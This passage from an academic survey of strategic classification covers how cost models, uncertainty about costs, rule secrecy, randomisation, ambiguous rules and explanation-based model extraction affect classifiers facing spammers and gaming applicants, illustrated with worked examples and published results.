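| Squared distance (Brückner and Scheffer) | Proportional to ‖y − x‖² | 4 |
| Separable (Hardt and colleagues) | max(0, c2(y) − c1(x)) | 2 upward and 0 back, if the price is linear |
| Budget (Mądry and colleagues) | Free within the limit, otherwise impossible | 0 or impossible |
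| Measured in the field (Björkegren and colleagues) | ½ × C × n² for a change of n units, with C estimated from behaviour | 4 |

The choice of cost model affects which features the designer expects people to change. Suppose a linear filter has weights of 3 and 4 on two features, and a sender needs to lower the score by 5. If costs are linear and equal, the sender changes only the second feature, by 1.25. If costs are squared, two small changes have a lower total cost than one large one, so the sender changes the features by 0.6 and 0.8. Under a maximum-norm budget, an attacker who can move each feature by up to 0.72 will move both by the full amount, although slightly less would be enough.

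Models also differ in how far past the threshold an attacker goes. Li and Vorobeychik (2018) compare two attackers. One makes the lowest-cost change that gets the message accepted, and gives up if that cost exceeds a limit. The other keeps lowering the message's score as long as the reduction is worth more than the extra cost, which leaves a margin of safety, as in the 2013 attack on PDF classifiers.

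Separable costs are convenient in theory but hard to defend as a description of people, because they require either a move or its reverse to be free. Sundaram and colleagues give the example of a student whose true average is 80 in mathematics and 95 in literature. This student would need some effort to appear to have the opposite marks, and so would a student with the opposite strengths.

Only the model in the last row of the table is based on observed behaviour. For the other models, researchers chose the form of the cost for mathematical convenience or from general knowledge of the problem, then set its size by hand or by testing several values.

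### Substitutes that a cost function leaves out

Li and Vorobeychik pointed out in *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification* (2014) that the cost function in the standard model of spam is wrong because it treats two changes as unrelated even when one makes up for the other. Suppose every word has a weight of 1 in Lowd and Meek's linear cost function. Replacing "money" with "cash" or misspelling "clearance" as "claerance" then costs 2, because one word disappears and another appears, although the reader gets the same message.

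Their alternative groups interchangeable features and counts a cost only if nothing in the group replaces the original word. Replacing "money" with "cash" then adds no cost. A spammer with a cost limit of 5 could make only two such swaps under the old model but any number under the new one. In simulated attacks on filters trained with emails from the energy company Enron, grouping words that differed by a few letters greatly reduced the cost of evasion, and larger groups reduced it further.

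Spammers' ability to substitute words affects how many features a filter should use. Designers usually discard weak features to keep a filter from fitting chance patterns in its training data. But if a filter checks for "money" but not "cash", a spammer can write "cash" instead. Li and Vorobeychik trained four types of classifier using between 5 and 1,000 words from the Enron emails as features. When the simulated spammer could evade the filter, the classifiers generally needed more words to reach their lowest error rate than they did without evasion.

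They tried two defences. The simpler one treats each group of substitutes as a single feature, so the filter only records whether any word from the group is present. On the Enron data it often beat Brückner and Scheffer's leader model by a wide margin, but it did relatively poorly on Ling-Spam. The second defence trains a filter against a simulated spammer for each type of spam in the training data, using whatever cost function the designer supplies. It beat the leader model on all three collections they tested. That comparison favours the second defence, because the test spammers followed the cost model it was trained against, while the leader model assumes squared distances.

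Their 2018 paper describes a more flexible method that works with almost any classifier and attack model. The designer trains a filter, simulates the attack, adds the messages that got through to the training data, and repeats this until the attack produces nothing new, which usually took 5 to 20 rounds. Li and Vorobeychik report that the resulting filters held up well in several tests where the attacker didn't behave as the designer had assumed. The designer still has to think of the substitutes, or at least of some attack that uses them.

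### When the price is wrong

Someone who designs a rule for people faces a further problem, because either overestimating or underestimating the cost of moving can do harm. In the seven-case example, a cut-off of 6 classifies every case correctly if moving costs 1 per unit and every case seeks acceptance. If the true cost is 0.8 per unit, the bad case at 3 can reach the cut-off at a cost of 2.4 and is accepted. If it is 1.5, reaching the cut-off would cost the good case at 4 a total of 3, so it gives up.

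Overestimating how far people will move is cautious, but it can still cause errors. A strict rule relies on good people moving to meet it, and some won't if moving costs more than the designer assumed. *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* (Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld, 2023) explains this problem and studies designers who can't learn the costs by trying one rule after another, such as a financial regulator or a school that can't ethically experiment with its tests.

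Any error in the relative costs of changing different features can provably cause a severe loss of accuracy in the worst case. For any two different sets of relative costs, there is a population where a perfect linear rule exists for each set, but a rule that is perfect under one set is right only half the time under the other.

That population is chosen to make the designer fail, so Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld also analysed a more ordinary one. Good and bad people are equally common, and their features follow normal distributions with the same spread in every direction. Let m be the distance from the midpoint to the average of either class, σ the standard deviation, and e the error that the wrong costs introduce into the predicted movement. Accuracy falls by

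Φ(m/σ) − ½ × [Φ((m − e)/σ) + Φ((m + e)/σ)]

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If m is two standard deviations, a designer who knows the costs gets 97.7% of decisions right. The table gives the accuracy for a designer who doesn't.

| Error in predicted movement | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.5 standard deviations | 96.3% |
| 1 standard deviation | 92.0% |
| 2 standard deviations | 75.0% |

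A moderate error in predicted movement is therefore tolerable in this population. But when the price is low, a tiny error in it can cause a large error in predicted movement. If acceptance is worth 2.5, mistaking a price of 1.01 per unit for 1.00 changes the predicted limit from 2.48 units to 2.50. Mistaking 0.02 for 0.01, an error of the same size, changes the limit from 125 units to 250. A designer should be most careful about the features that people can change most easily, and may do best to give them little weight.

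Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld propose specifying a range of plausible costs and choosing the rule with the lowest worst-case loss over that range. In the seven-case example, suppose the designer knows only that the price is between 0.8 and 1.5. No cut-off avoids errors across the whole range, but a cut-off of 6 makes at most one, while 5 and 7 can each make two.

For linear rules, the costs matter only through R, the most anyone can change their score. The algorithm finds the value of R in the plausible range for which the current rule performs worst, adjusts the weights to improve performance at that value, and repeats. Good people who seek acceptance again cause difficulty, because they make the loss non-convex. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld proved that adding a penalty of λ × R makes the problem convex again, as long as λ is at least the proportion of people who are truly qualified. The algorithm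 then approaches the best worst-case solution to the penalised problem. This protects the designer only if the true cost is in the range, and a wider range makes the rule more cautious.

### When today's rule changes tomorrow's price

Even a correct estimate of applicants' costs can go out of date, because the decision rule itself can change those costs. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* describes what happened when American colleges stopped requiring standardised tests during the pandemic. The demand for test preparation and its price both fell, while families spent more on essay coaching and extracurricular activities. A college that changes how much weight it gives test scores this year will therefore face applicants with different costs next year.

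The paper models two years of admissions. The college knows this year's costs but only a range for next year's, and that range depends on the rule it chooses now. It chooses the rule that minimizes total loss over both years, assuming that next year's costs will be the worst in that range and that it will then use the best rule for those costs.

The researchers tested this on 10,000 simulated applicants, using published statistics for test scores and numbers of activities. They compared a college that anticipates its effect on costs with one that considers only the current year. The figures are averages per 100 applicants.

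| | Anticipates the effect | Ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions, year 1 | 26.8 | 25.9 |
| Wrong decisions, year 2 | 7.4 | 23.7 |
| Qualified applicants who change their features, year 1 | 23.5 | 9.1 |
| Unqualified applicants who change their features, year 1 | 13.4 | 24.6 |
| All applicants who change their features, year 2 | 2.5 | 18.3 |

The college that looks ahead makes slightly more errors in the first year and far fewer in the second, mainly because it chooses a rule that makes gaming harder the following year. Honest applicants bear some of the burden, since more than twice as many qualified people have to change their applications in the first year.

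The size of the benefit depends on numbers the researchers chose for how each admission criterion affects later costs. The simulation shows that anticipating this effect can help, but a real college would first have to find out how its rules change the price of coaching.

### When people misjudge their own costs

These models all assume that people compare costs and benefits correctly. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) replaces this assumption with prospect theory, a psychological account of how people make risky choices. In its model, people dislike a loss more than they like an equal gain, have only a rough idea of how close they are to being accepted, and overestimate small chances. With the paper's default settings, a person treats a 5% chance of acceptance as if it were about 11%.

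These biases can cause two kinds of error. Over-defence occurs when a designer prepares for manipulation that doesn't happen. Suppose the cases in the earlier example feel every cost as 2.25 times its true size, which is the paper's default for loss aversion. The good case at 4 could reach a cut-off of 6 at a cost of 2, but this feels like 4.5, so it stays where it is and the designer wrongly flags it. A cut-off of 5 would produce no errors, because the good case at 4 will still move one unit and the bad case at 3 won't move two. Under-defence is the opposite error, and it occurs if the bad case at 3 fears rejection so much that it accepts a cost of 3 for something worth 2.5 and gets past the cut-off of 6.

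Lv and colleagues compared a classifier trained for rational people with one trained for people who have these biases. On spam data, the first was right 83.9% of the time when people behaved rationally and 78.4% when they didn't. The second was right 82.9% and 89.3% of the time, respectively. The pattern was similar on census income data, but the second classifier was 3.2 percentage points less accurate than the first when people were rational.

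These tests again simulated people's behaviour, using the same kinds of bias that the new classifier was trained for. The results show that a designer can benefit from correctly anticipating people's biases, as from knowing their costs, but not which biases applicants or spammers have. Lv and colleagues suggest estimating the biases from records of people's features before and after manipulation, but a designer who sees only the submitted features won't have such records.

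## Information: what each side is assumed to know

In the seven-case example, a cut-off of 6 classifies every case correctly because the good cases at 4 and 5 move up to it. They can do that only if they know the cut-off. If everyone believes it is 5 when it is actually 6, the good case at 4 moves to 5, the one at 5 stays there, and the designer wrongly flags both. Most of the models so far avoid this problem by assuming that the manipulator knows the rule and that the designer knows what the manipulator wants.

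### The case for secrecy, and the replies

A manipulator who doesn't know a rule can't work out the easiest way past it. Biggio and colleagues' spammer, unsure how strict the filter was, stopped trying to disguise spam. In the Kenyan phone experiment, participants' manipulation harmed the performance of standard rules more once they knew how the rules worked.

One reply is that rules leak. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) mentions SCHUFA, a secret German credit score that volunteers tried to reconstruct from data donated by the public. *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings* (Vorobeychik and Li, 2014) shows that such leaks are hard to prevent. It proves that if a designer can efficiently learn a type of classifier from examples, an attacker who knows the type can efficiently learn the designer's classifier from enough of its decisions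 on typical inputs. The attacker's task may even be easier than the designer's, because some classifier of the known type is certain to fit those decisions perfectly, while none may fit the designer's data.

The other reply is that a lender may owe an explanation to someone it refuses, who might want to correct a mistake or qualify next time, whereas nobody owes one to a spammer. Ghalme and colleagues note that the right to an explanation is much debated and that firms have felt little pressure to publish their models. They looked for a reason to publish that would appeal to the firms themselves.

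### When hiding a rule hurts the institution

Suppose a lender uses a rule like Hardt and colleagues', which allows for gaming by people who know it, but keeps the rule secret. Applicants estimate it from the features and results of other people. Ghalme and colleagues define the price of opacity as

error rate when people respond to their estimate − error rate when they respond to the true rule

They proved that this price is positive, so that secrecy makes the lender less accurate, whenever

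share of people whose decision changes > 2 × error rate of the same rule when published

Each decision that secrecy changes was either right or wrong under the published rule. The number of wrong ones can't exceed the published rule's total errors. If secrecy changes more than twice as many decisions as the published rule gets wrong, it must make more right decisions wrong than it corrects.

The table applies the condition to the seven cases, where acceptance is worth 2.5 and moving costs 1 per unit.

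| Actual cut-off | Believed cut-off | Cases whose decision changes | Errors if published | Errors if secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5 | Good at 4 and 5 | 0 | 2 |
| 6 | 7 | Good at 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | Bad at 3, good at 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | Bad at 2 and 3 | 2 | 0 |

The condition holds for a cut-off of 6, which produces no errors when published, and secrecy does harm. It fails for the other two cut-offs. With a cut-off of 4, which is not adjusted for gaming, secrecy removes both errors.

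Every change in the table is from accepted to flagged, and Ghalme and colleagues proved that this is always so. Someone who knows the rule gets accepted whenever that is worthwhile, and not knowing it can only prevent this. Secrecy therefore helps only by keeping out unqualified people who would have gamed the rule. If legitimate senders never alter their mail, as in the 2004 spam model, secrecy affects only spammers, so hiding a given filter can't make it less accurate. Hiding a cut-off can make a lender's decisions less accurate if the lender has raised it and relies on good applicants to reach it.

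A small mistake by applicants about the cut-off can lead to many wrong rejections. Suppose scores follow a standard normal distribution, people above 0 qualify, each unit of movement costs 1 and acceptance is worth 2. A published cut-off of 2 produces no errors. If applicants think it is 1.9, the cut-off they imagine and the real one treat only 0.6% of people differently, those who start between 1.9 and 2. But qualified people who start below 1.9 move only to 1.9, and those who start between 1.9 and 2 stay where they are. The lender wrongly rejects both groups, which together make up 47.7% of the population. An estimate of 2.1 would do much less harm, because only the 4% of people who start between 0 and 0.1 would give up.

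In simulations of such a population, applicants who had seen about 100 decisions estimated the rule accurately, yet the error rate was still about 30 percentage points higher than with a published rule. Ghalme and colleagues also used 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, a peer-to-peer lending platform, and treated the platform's risk grades as the true classes. Keeping the rule secret raised the error rate by about 9 percentage points when applicants saw few examples and still by about 4 when they saw 4,096. With few examples, the secret rule rejected roughly half of the qualified applicants it would have accepted if published.

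They then let applicants learn only from their contacts in Prosper's social network. One applicant would have got a loan without changing anything, but nearly all of this person's contacts had been refused. Misled by that sample, the applicant changed some features and was refused too. Secrecy can therefore favour people with well-informed friends. The features and social connections are real, but the researchers simulated how applicants responded, so the size of the effect among real borrowers is unknown.

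The comparison also keeps the rule the same. A lender that planned for secrecy might choose a different rule, but it would need to predict what applicants will believe the rule is. Ghalme and colleagues showed that the usual learning guarantees hold again if the lender can predict this. The simplest way to know what applicants believe is to publish the rule.

### Choosing a rule at random

Designers can also make a rule unpredictable by switching between classifiers. Vorobeychik and Li studied a designer with two classifiers that disagree on a share D of inputs. Each input goes to the first with probability p and to the second otherwise. The attacker has seen unlimited examples of the decisions but doesn't know which classifier will handle the next input.

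In a targeted attack, the attacker looks for one input that gets past one of the classifiers. It always works if the designer happens to use that classifier, and works with probability 1 − D if the designer uses the other. The attacker does best to target the classifier in more frequent use, so the designer should use each half the time. The attack then succeeds with probability

1 − D/2

If two classifiers disagree on 20% of inputs and the defender chooses between them at random with equal probability, an attacker can predict at most 90% of decisions on average, compared with 100% against a single classifier. With an 80–20 split, the attacker could predict 96%. Vorobeychik and Li found it surprising that an equal split is best regardless of how accurate each classifier is.

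This is weak protection when both classifiers are good. Two classifiers that each make errors on 5% of inputs can disagree on at most 10%, so a targeted attack still succeeds at least 95% of the time. Less accurate classifiers could do better against it, though Vorobeychik and Li don't recommend them. In their tests on Enron emails, a mixture of two filters trained on different features was harder to copy, but the benefit faded with more training data because the filters became more alike.

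An indiscriminate attack affects a broad share of inputs, and randomising between classifiers usually makes the result worse. Suppose an attack spoils 30% of decisions whichever classifier is in use, and the two classifiers get 5% and 10% of the remaining decisions wrong. The total error is 33.5% with the better classifier, 37% with the worse one, and 35.25% if each is used half the time. Randomising can still help if it leads the attacker to attack a classifier that is much harder to damage. Vorobeychik and Li place ordinary spam nearer the indiscriminate type and spear phishing, which aims at particular people, nearer the targeted type.

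*On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (Hutton, Melrod and Shao, 2026) uses randomness for another purpose. People arrive one at a time, and the designer can change the rule after each. For each person, the designer draws a rule at random and reveals it before the person responds. The designer knows which features each person could switch to, but sees only the features they present and, afterwards, their true class.

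Revealing the draw is better for the designer than hiding it. The designer's regret is the number of mistakes beyond those of the best single rule in hindsight. Hutton and colleagues cite an earlier proof by Ahmadi and colleagues that if people know only the probabilities, regret may grow in proportion to the number of people. If people see the draw, regret can grow more slowly, so the average excess error per person shrinks towards zero.

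One of the new algorithms shows what the randomness is for. Suppose the designer has n candidate rules, one of which makes no mistakes, and expects T people. With probability √(log n / T), the designer accepts the next person unconditionally. That person has no reason to change anything, so the designer sees their real features and can discard every candidate that would have got the decision wrong. The rest of the time, the designer picks one of the surviving candidates at random. The expected number of mistakes is at most of the order of

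√(T × log n)

With 1,000 candidates and 10,000 people, this is about 263, ignoring constant factors, whereas trying the candidates one at a time and dropping each when it fails could take 999 mistakes. The designer would accept about 263 people unconditionally, which might be expensive for a lender.

In the worst case, randomness stops helping once the learner has classified enough people. Let k be the largest number of alternatives open to any person, and d the number of mistakes an opponent could force on the best learner if nobody gamed the classifier. Hutton and colleagues proved that once the number of people, T, exceeds d × k², an opponent can force any algorithm to make on the order of d × k mistakes, the same lower limit as for algorithms without randomness. With d = 5 and k = 20, this happens after 2,000 people.

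If no candidate is perfect, their best algorithm has regret on the order of √(T × log n), which matches the best possible rate without gaming. To achieve this, the designer must sometimes use rules outside the list of candidates. The guarantees also require the designer to know every change people can make, which is difficult when spammers keep inventing tricks.

### Revealing part of the rule

A designer can also publish several possible rules and keep secret which one applies. Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026), in *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, give the example of a firm that says its interview will test either problem-solving or knowledge of algorithms. Candidates who are good at only one must prepare for both or risk failing. In the model, the announced set must include the real rule, and people change their features only if every rule in the set would then accept them. A regulator can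 limit how large or varied the set is.

In the seven-case example, a published cut-off of 4 lets in the bad cases at 2 and 3. Suppose the designer keeps that cut-off but says only that it lies between 4 and 6. People who want to be certain of passing aim for 6, which is too far for either bad case to move. The good cases are already at or above 4, so the designer makes no errors. But the good cases at 4 and 5 move up by 2 and 1 when they didn't need to move at all.

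Hikri and Rosenfeld proved that hiding only the cut-off of a linear rule in this way has the same effect on decisions as raising the cost of manipulation. Hiding the cut-off can discourage gaming, but it can't make the rule more accurate than the best linear rule would be if nobody gamed. Announcing several rules with different weights can produce that higher accuracy. Each linear rule accepts everything on one side of a straight boundary, and the region that all of them accept can have corners. Because people respond to that region, a single linear rule can then separate groups that no straight line could separate if nobody gamed.

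If the rule stays fixed, adding more possibilities never lowers the social burden. The burden can still fall if the extra freedom leads the designer to choose a better rule.

To predict behaviour, the designer must find the easiest move that satisfies every announced possibility. If each of d weights may lie anywhere in a range, checking the 2^d combinations of extreme values is enough, but with 30 features there are over a billion. Hikri and Rosenfeld proved that a shorter procedure gives the exact answer. It finds the combination least favourable to the current move, adds it to a list, finds the easiest move that satisfies the whole list, and repeats until no combination would reject the move. In practice this took about d rounds or fewer, although the worst case is exponential.

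On artificial data whose class boundary had corners, an ordinary rule was 62.9% accurate under gaming and a standard strategic classifier was 88.4% accurate. Announcing two possible rules raised accuracy to 94.5%, and announcing three raised it to 99.2%. The researchers had built the data so that three lines would separate the classes. On American employment records, with simulated gaming, accuracy rose as the permitted ranges widened and then levelled off. Adding the same vagueness to a rule trained for full disclosure reduced its accuracy to about 50%, so a designer who wants to withhold information needs to plan for it during training.

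These results assume that everyone prepares for the worst case. An applicant who gambles on the easier interview may behave differently. The firm may also be treating applicants unfairly, because it gains accuracy by making them prepare for tests it never intended to give.

### Answers that give the boundary away

The right amount to reveal also depends on what the manipulator already knows. Gaikwad (2026), in *Information Design Against Gaming and Learning Adversaries*, studies a classifier that can accept an input, flag it or abstain, for example by sending it to a human reviewer. It may abstain on only a fixed share of ordinary traffic, say 30%. It could abstain on inputs picked at random or on those closest to the decision boundary.

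Abstaining near the boundary works better than abstaining at random against an attacker who knows the boundary and wants an accepted input just inside it. A wide enough abstention band stops every such attempt, while random abstention lets 70% through. But an attacker who is still searching for the boundary can infer from an abstention in the band that the boundary is nearby.

Gaikwad's main theorems compare the number of queries needed to reconstruct the classifier with an error rate of ε. With d as the VC dimension, and ignoring smaller factors, they give

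- abstaining near the boundary: d × log(1/ε)
- abstaining at random, in the worst case: d × log(1/ε) / ε

For an error rate of 1%, the second figure is 100 times the first. The gap disappears for linear classifiers on well-behaved data, such as normally distributed features. The first figure also holds only if the band is narrow, because abstentions from a wide band locate the boundary only roughly. A designer can mix the two methods, but no mixture does better than another against both attackers.

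The gap may not exist when attackers can choose their queries freely. In the proof for the narrow band, the attacker searches along one direction at a time, and each ordinary accept-or-flag answer halves the remaining distance. The same search should work under random abstention if the attacker repeats unanswered queries. If 30% of queries go unanswered, the search takes only about 1.4 times as many queries.

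Gaikwad trained linear classifiers on seven datasets and compared two kinds of attackers trying to copy them. One kind received only the classifier's decision on each query, while the other also received the nearest input that would have changed the decision. Attackers with this extra information needed between 5 and 200 times fewer queries to bring the copy's error down to 2%. On income data with 1,000 queries, their copy had an error rate of 0.1%, compared with 2.4% for the copy made from decisions alone.

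A common way to explain a decision is to give the smallest change that would have reversed it, as when a lender tells an applicant that a slightly higher income would have been enough. For a linear rule and ordinary distance, the shortest path to the boundary meets it at a right angle, so a single exact explanation of this kind reveals the whole boundary to anyone who knows the rule is linear. A lender that explains its decisions this way should assume that applicants can learn the rule.

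Gaikwad also simulated attackers who already knew the boundary. They succeeded in every trial when the classifier abstained at random and in none when it abstained on inputs within a band around the boundary. But that band covered about 90% of the test inputs, so a real system using it would leave most ordinary cases undecided.

### What the designer knows about the manipulator

The models differ as much in what they assume about the designer's knowledge as in what they assume about the manipulator's.

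| Model | What the manipulator knows about the rule | What the designer knows about the manipulator |
|---|---|---|
| Dalvi and colleagues | The original filter, but not its replacement | Exact payoffs and costs |
| Lowd and Meek | Answers to queries | Nothing, as the rule is fixed |
| Globerson and Roweis; Mądry and colleagues | Everything | A worst-case set of changes |
| Brückner and colleagues, simultaneous game | The designer's costs, but not the chosen rule | Exact costs |
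| Hardt and colleagues | Everything | Exact costs |
| Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld | Everything | A range of costs |
| Vorobeychik and Li | Many past decisions | The type of attack |
| Ghalme and colleagues | Some past decisions | Exact costs, but not people's estimates |
| Hutton and colleagues | The rule drawn for them | Every change open to them |
| Hikri and Rosenfeld | A set containing the rule | Exact costs and a worst-case attitude |
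| Gaikwad | Everything, or answers to queries | That either attacker may appear |
| Naveiro and colleagues | A guess about how the filter will decide | A probability distribution |

The last row is adversarial risk analysis, the method behind the probabilistic version of the 2004 filter described earlier. It drops the assumption of common knowledge, meaning that both sides know each other's payoffs and beliefs. The formula for disguised spam becomes

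share of spam arriving as x′ = the sum, over every possible original x, of P(x | spam) × P(the spammer turns x into x′)

In the 2004 model, the last factor is always 0 or 1. Allowing values in between can repair that model's most serious weakness. In the earlier two-word example, the spammer adds "syntax" to messages that contain "promotion", and the 2004 filter accepts any message that contains "promotion" without "syntax". The table shows the results when the designer is less sure that the spammer will use this disguise. The filter still flags a message when its odds of being spam exceed 5.5.

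| Designer's probability of disguise | Odds for "promotion" alone | Odds for both words | Spam caught if disguised | Spam caught if not disguised | Legitimate mail flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 160 | 80% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| 90% | 1.8 | 144 | 80% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| 60% | 7.0 | 97 | 80% | 80% | 5% |

If the designer thinks there is a 10% chance that the spammer does not disguise spam, the filter stays the same. Above about 31%, the filter flags both kinds of message and catches 80% of spam whatever the spammer does, but it also flags ten times as much legitimate mail.

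To estimate the probability that a message has been disguised, the designer must estimate how likely the spammer thinks the filter is to flag each version. That depends on what the spammer thinks the designer expects, and so on without end. Naveiro and colleagues suggest stopping at the level where the designer has no more information and using a neutral distribution there. In their tests they simplified this by centring the spammer's belief on the designer's own probability that the message is spam and varying the uncertainty around it.

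Their filter was 91.9% accurate on Spambase with one added word, compared with 76.1% for ordinary naive Bayes. They also tested a version that examined only a sample of the possible originals, against spammers who could add two words.

| Collection | Ordinary naive Bayes | Adversarial risk analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Spambase | 72.4% | 90.4% |
| Enron | 53.4% | 82.4% |
| Ling-Spam | 80.0% | 95.8% |

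Most of this improvement comes from anticipating the attack at all, which the 2004 filter also does. The fairer comparison is the earlier one, with a filter that uses a fixed guess about the spammer's beliefs. The probabilistic version outperformed that filter only when the guess was fairly inaccurate.

Sampling half of the possible originals halved the typical computing time for one-word attacks and reduced accuracy only from 91.9% to 90.5%. Sampling a tenth reduced accuracy to 84.1%. For larger problems, Gallego and colleagues moved the simulated attacks into the training stage, so the filter doesn't have to repeat them for every message.
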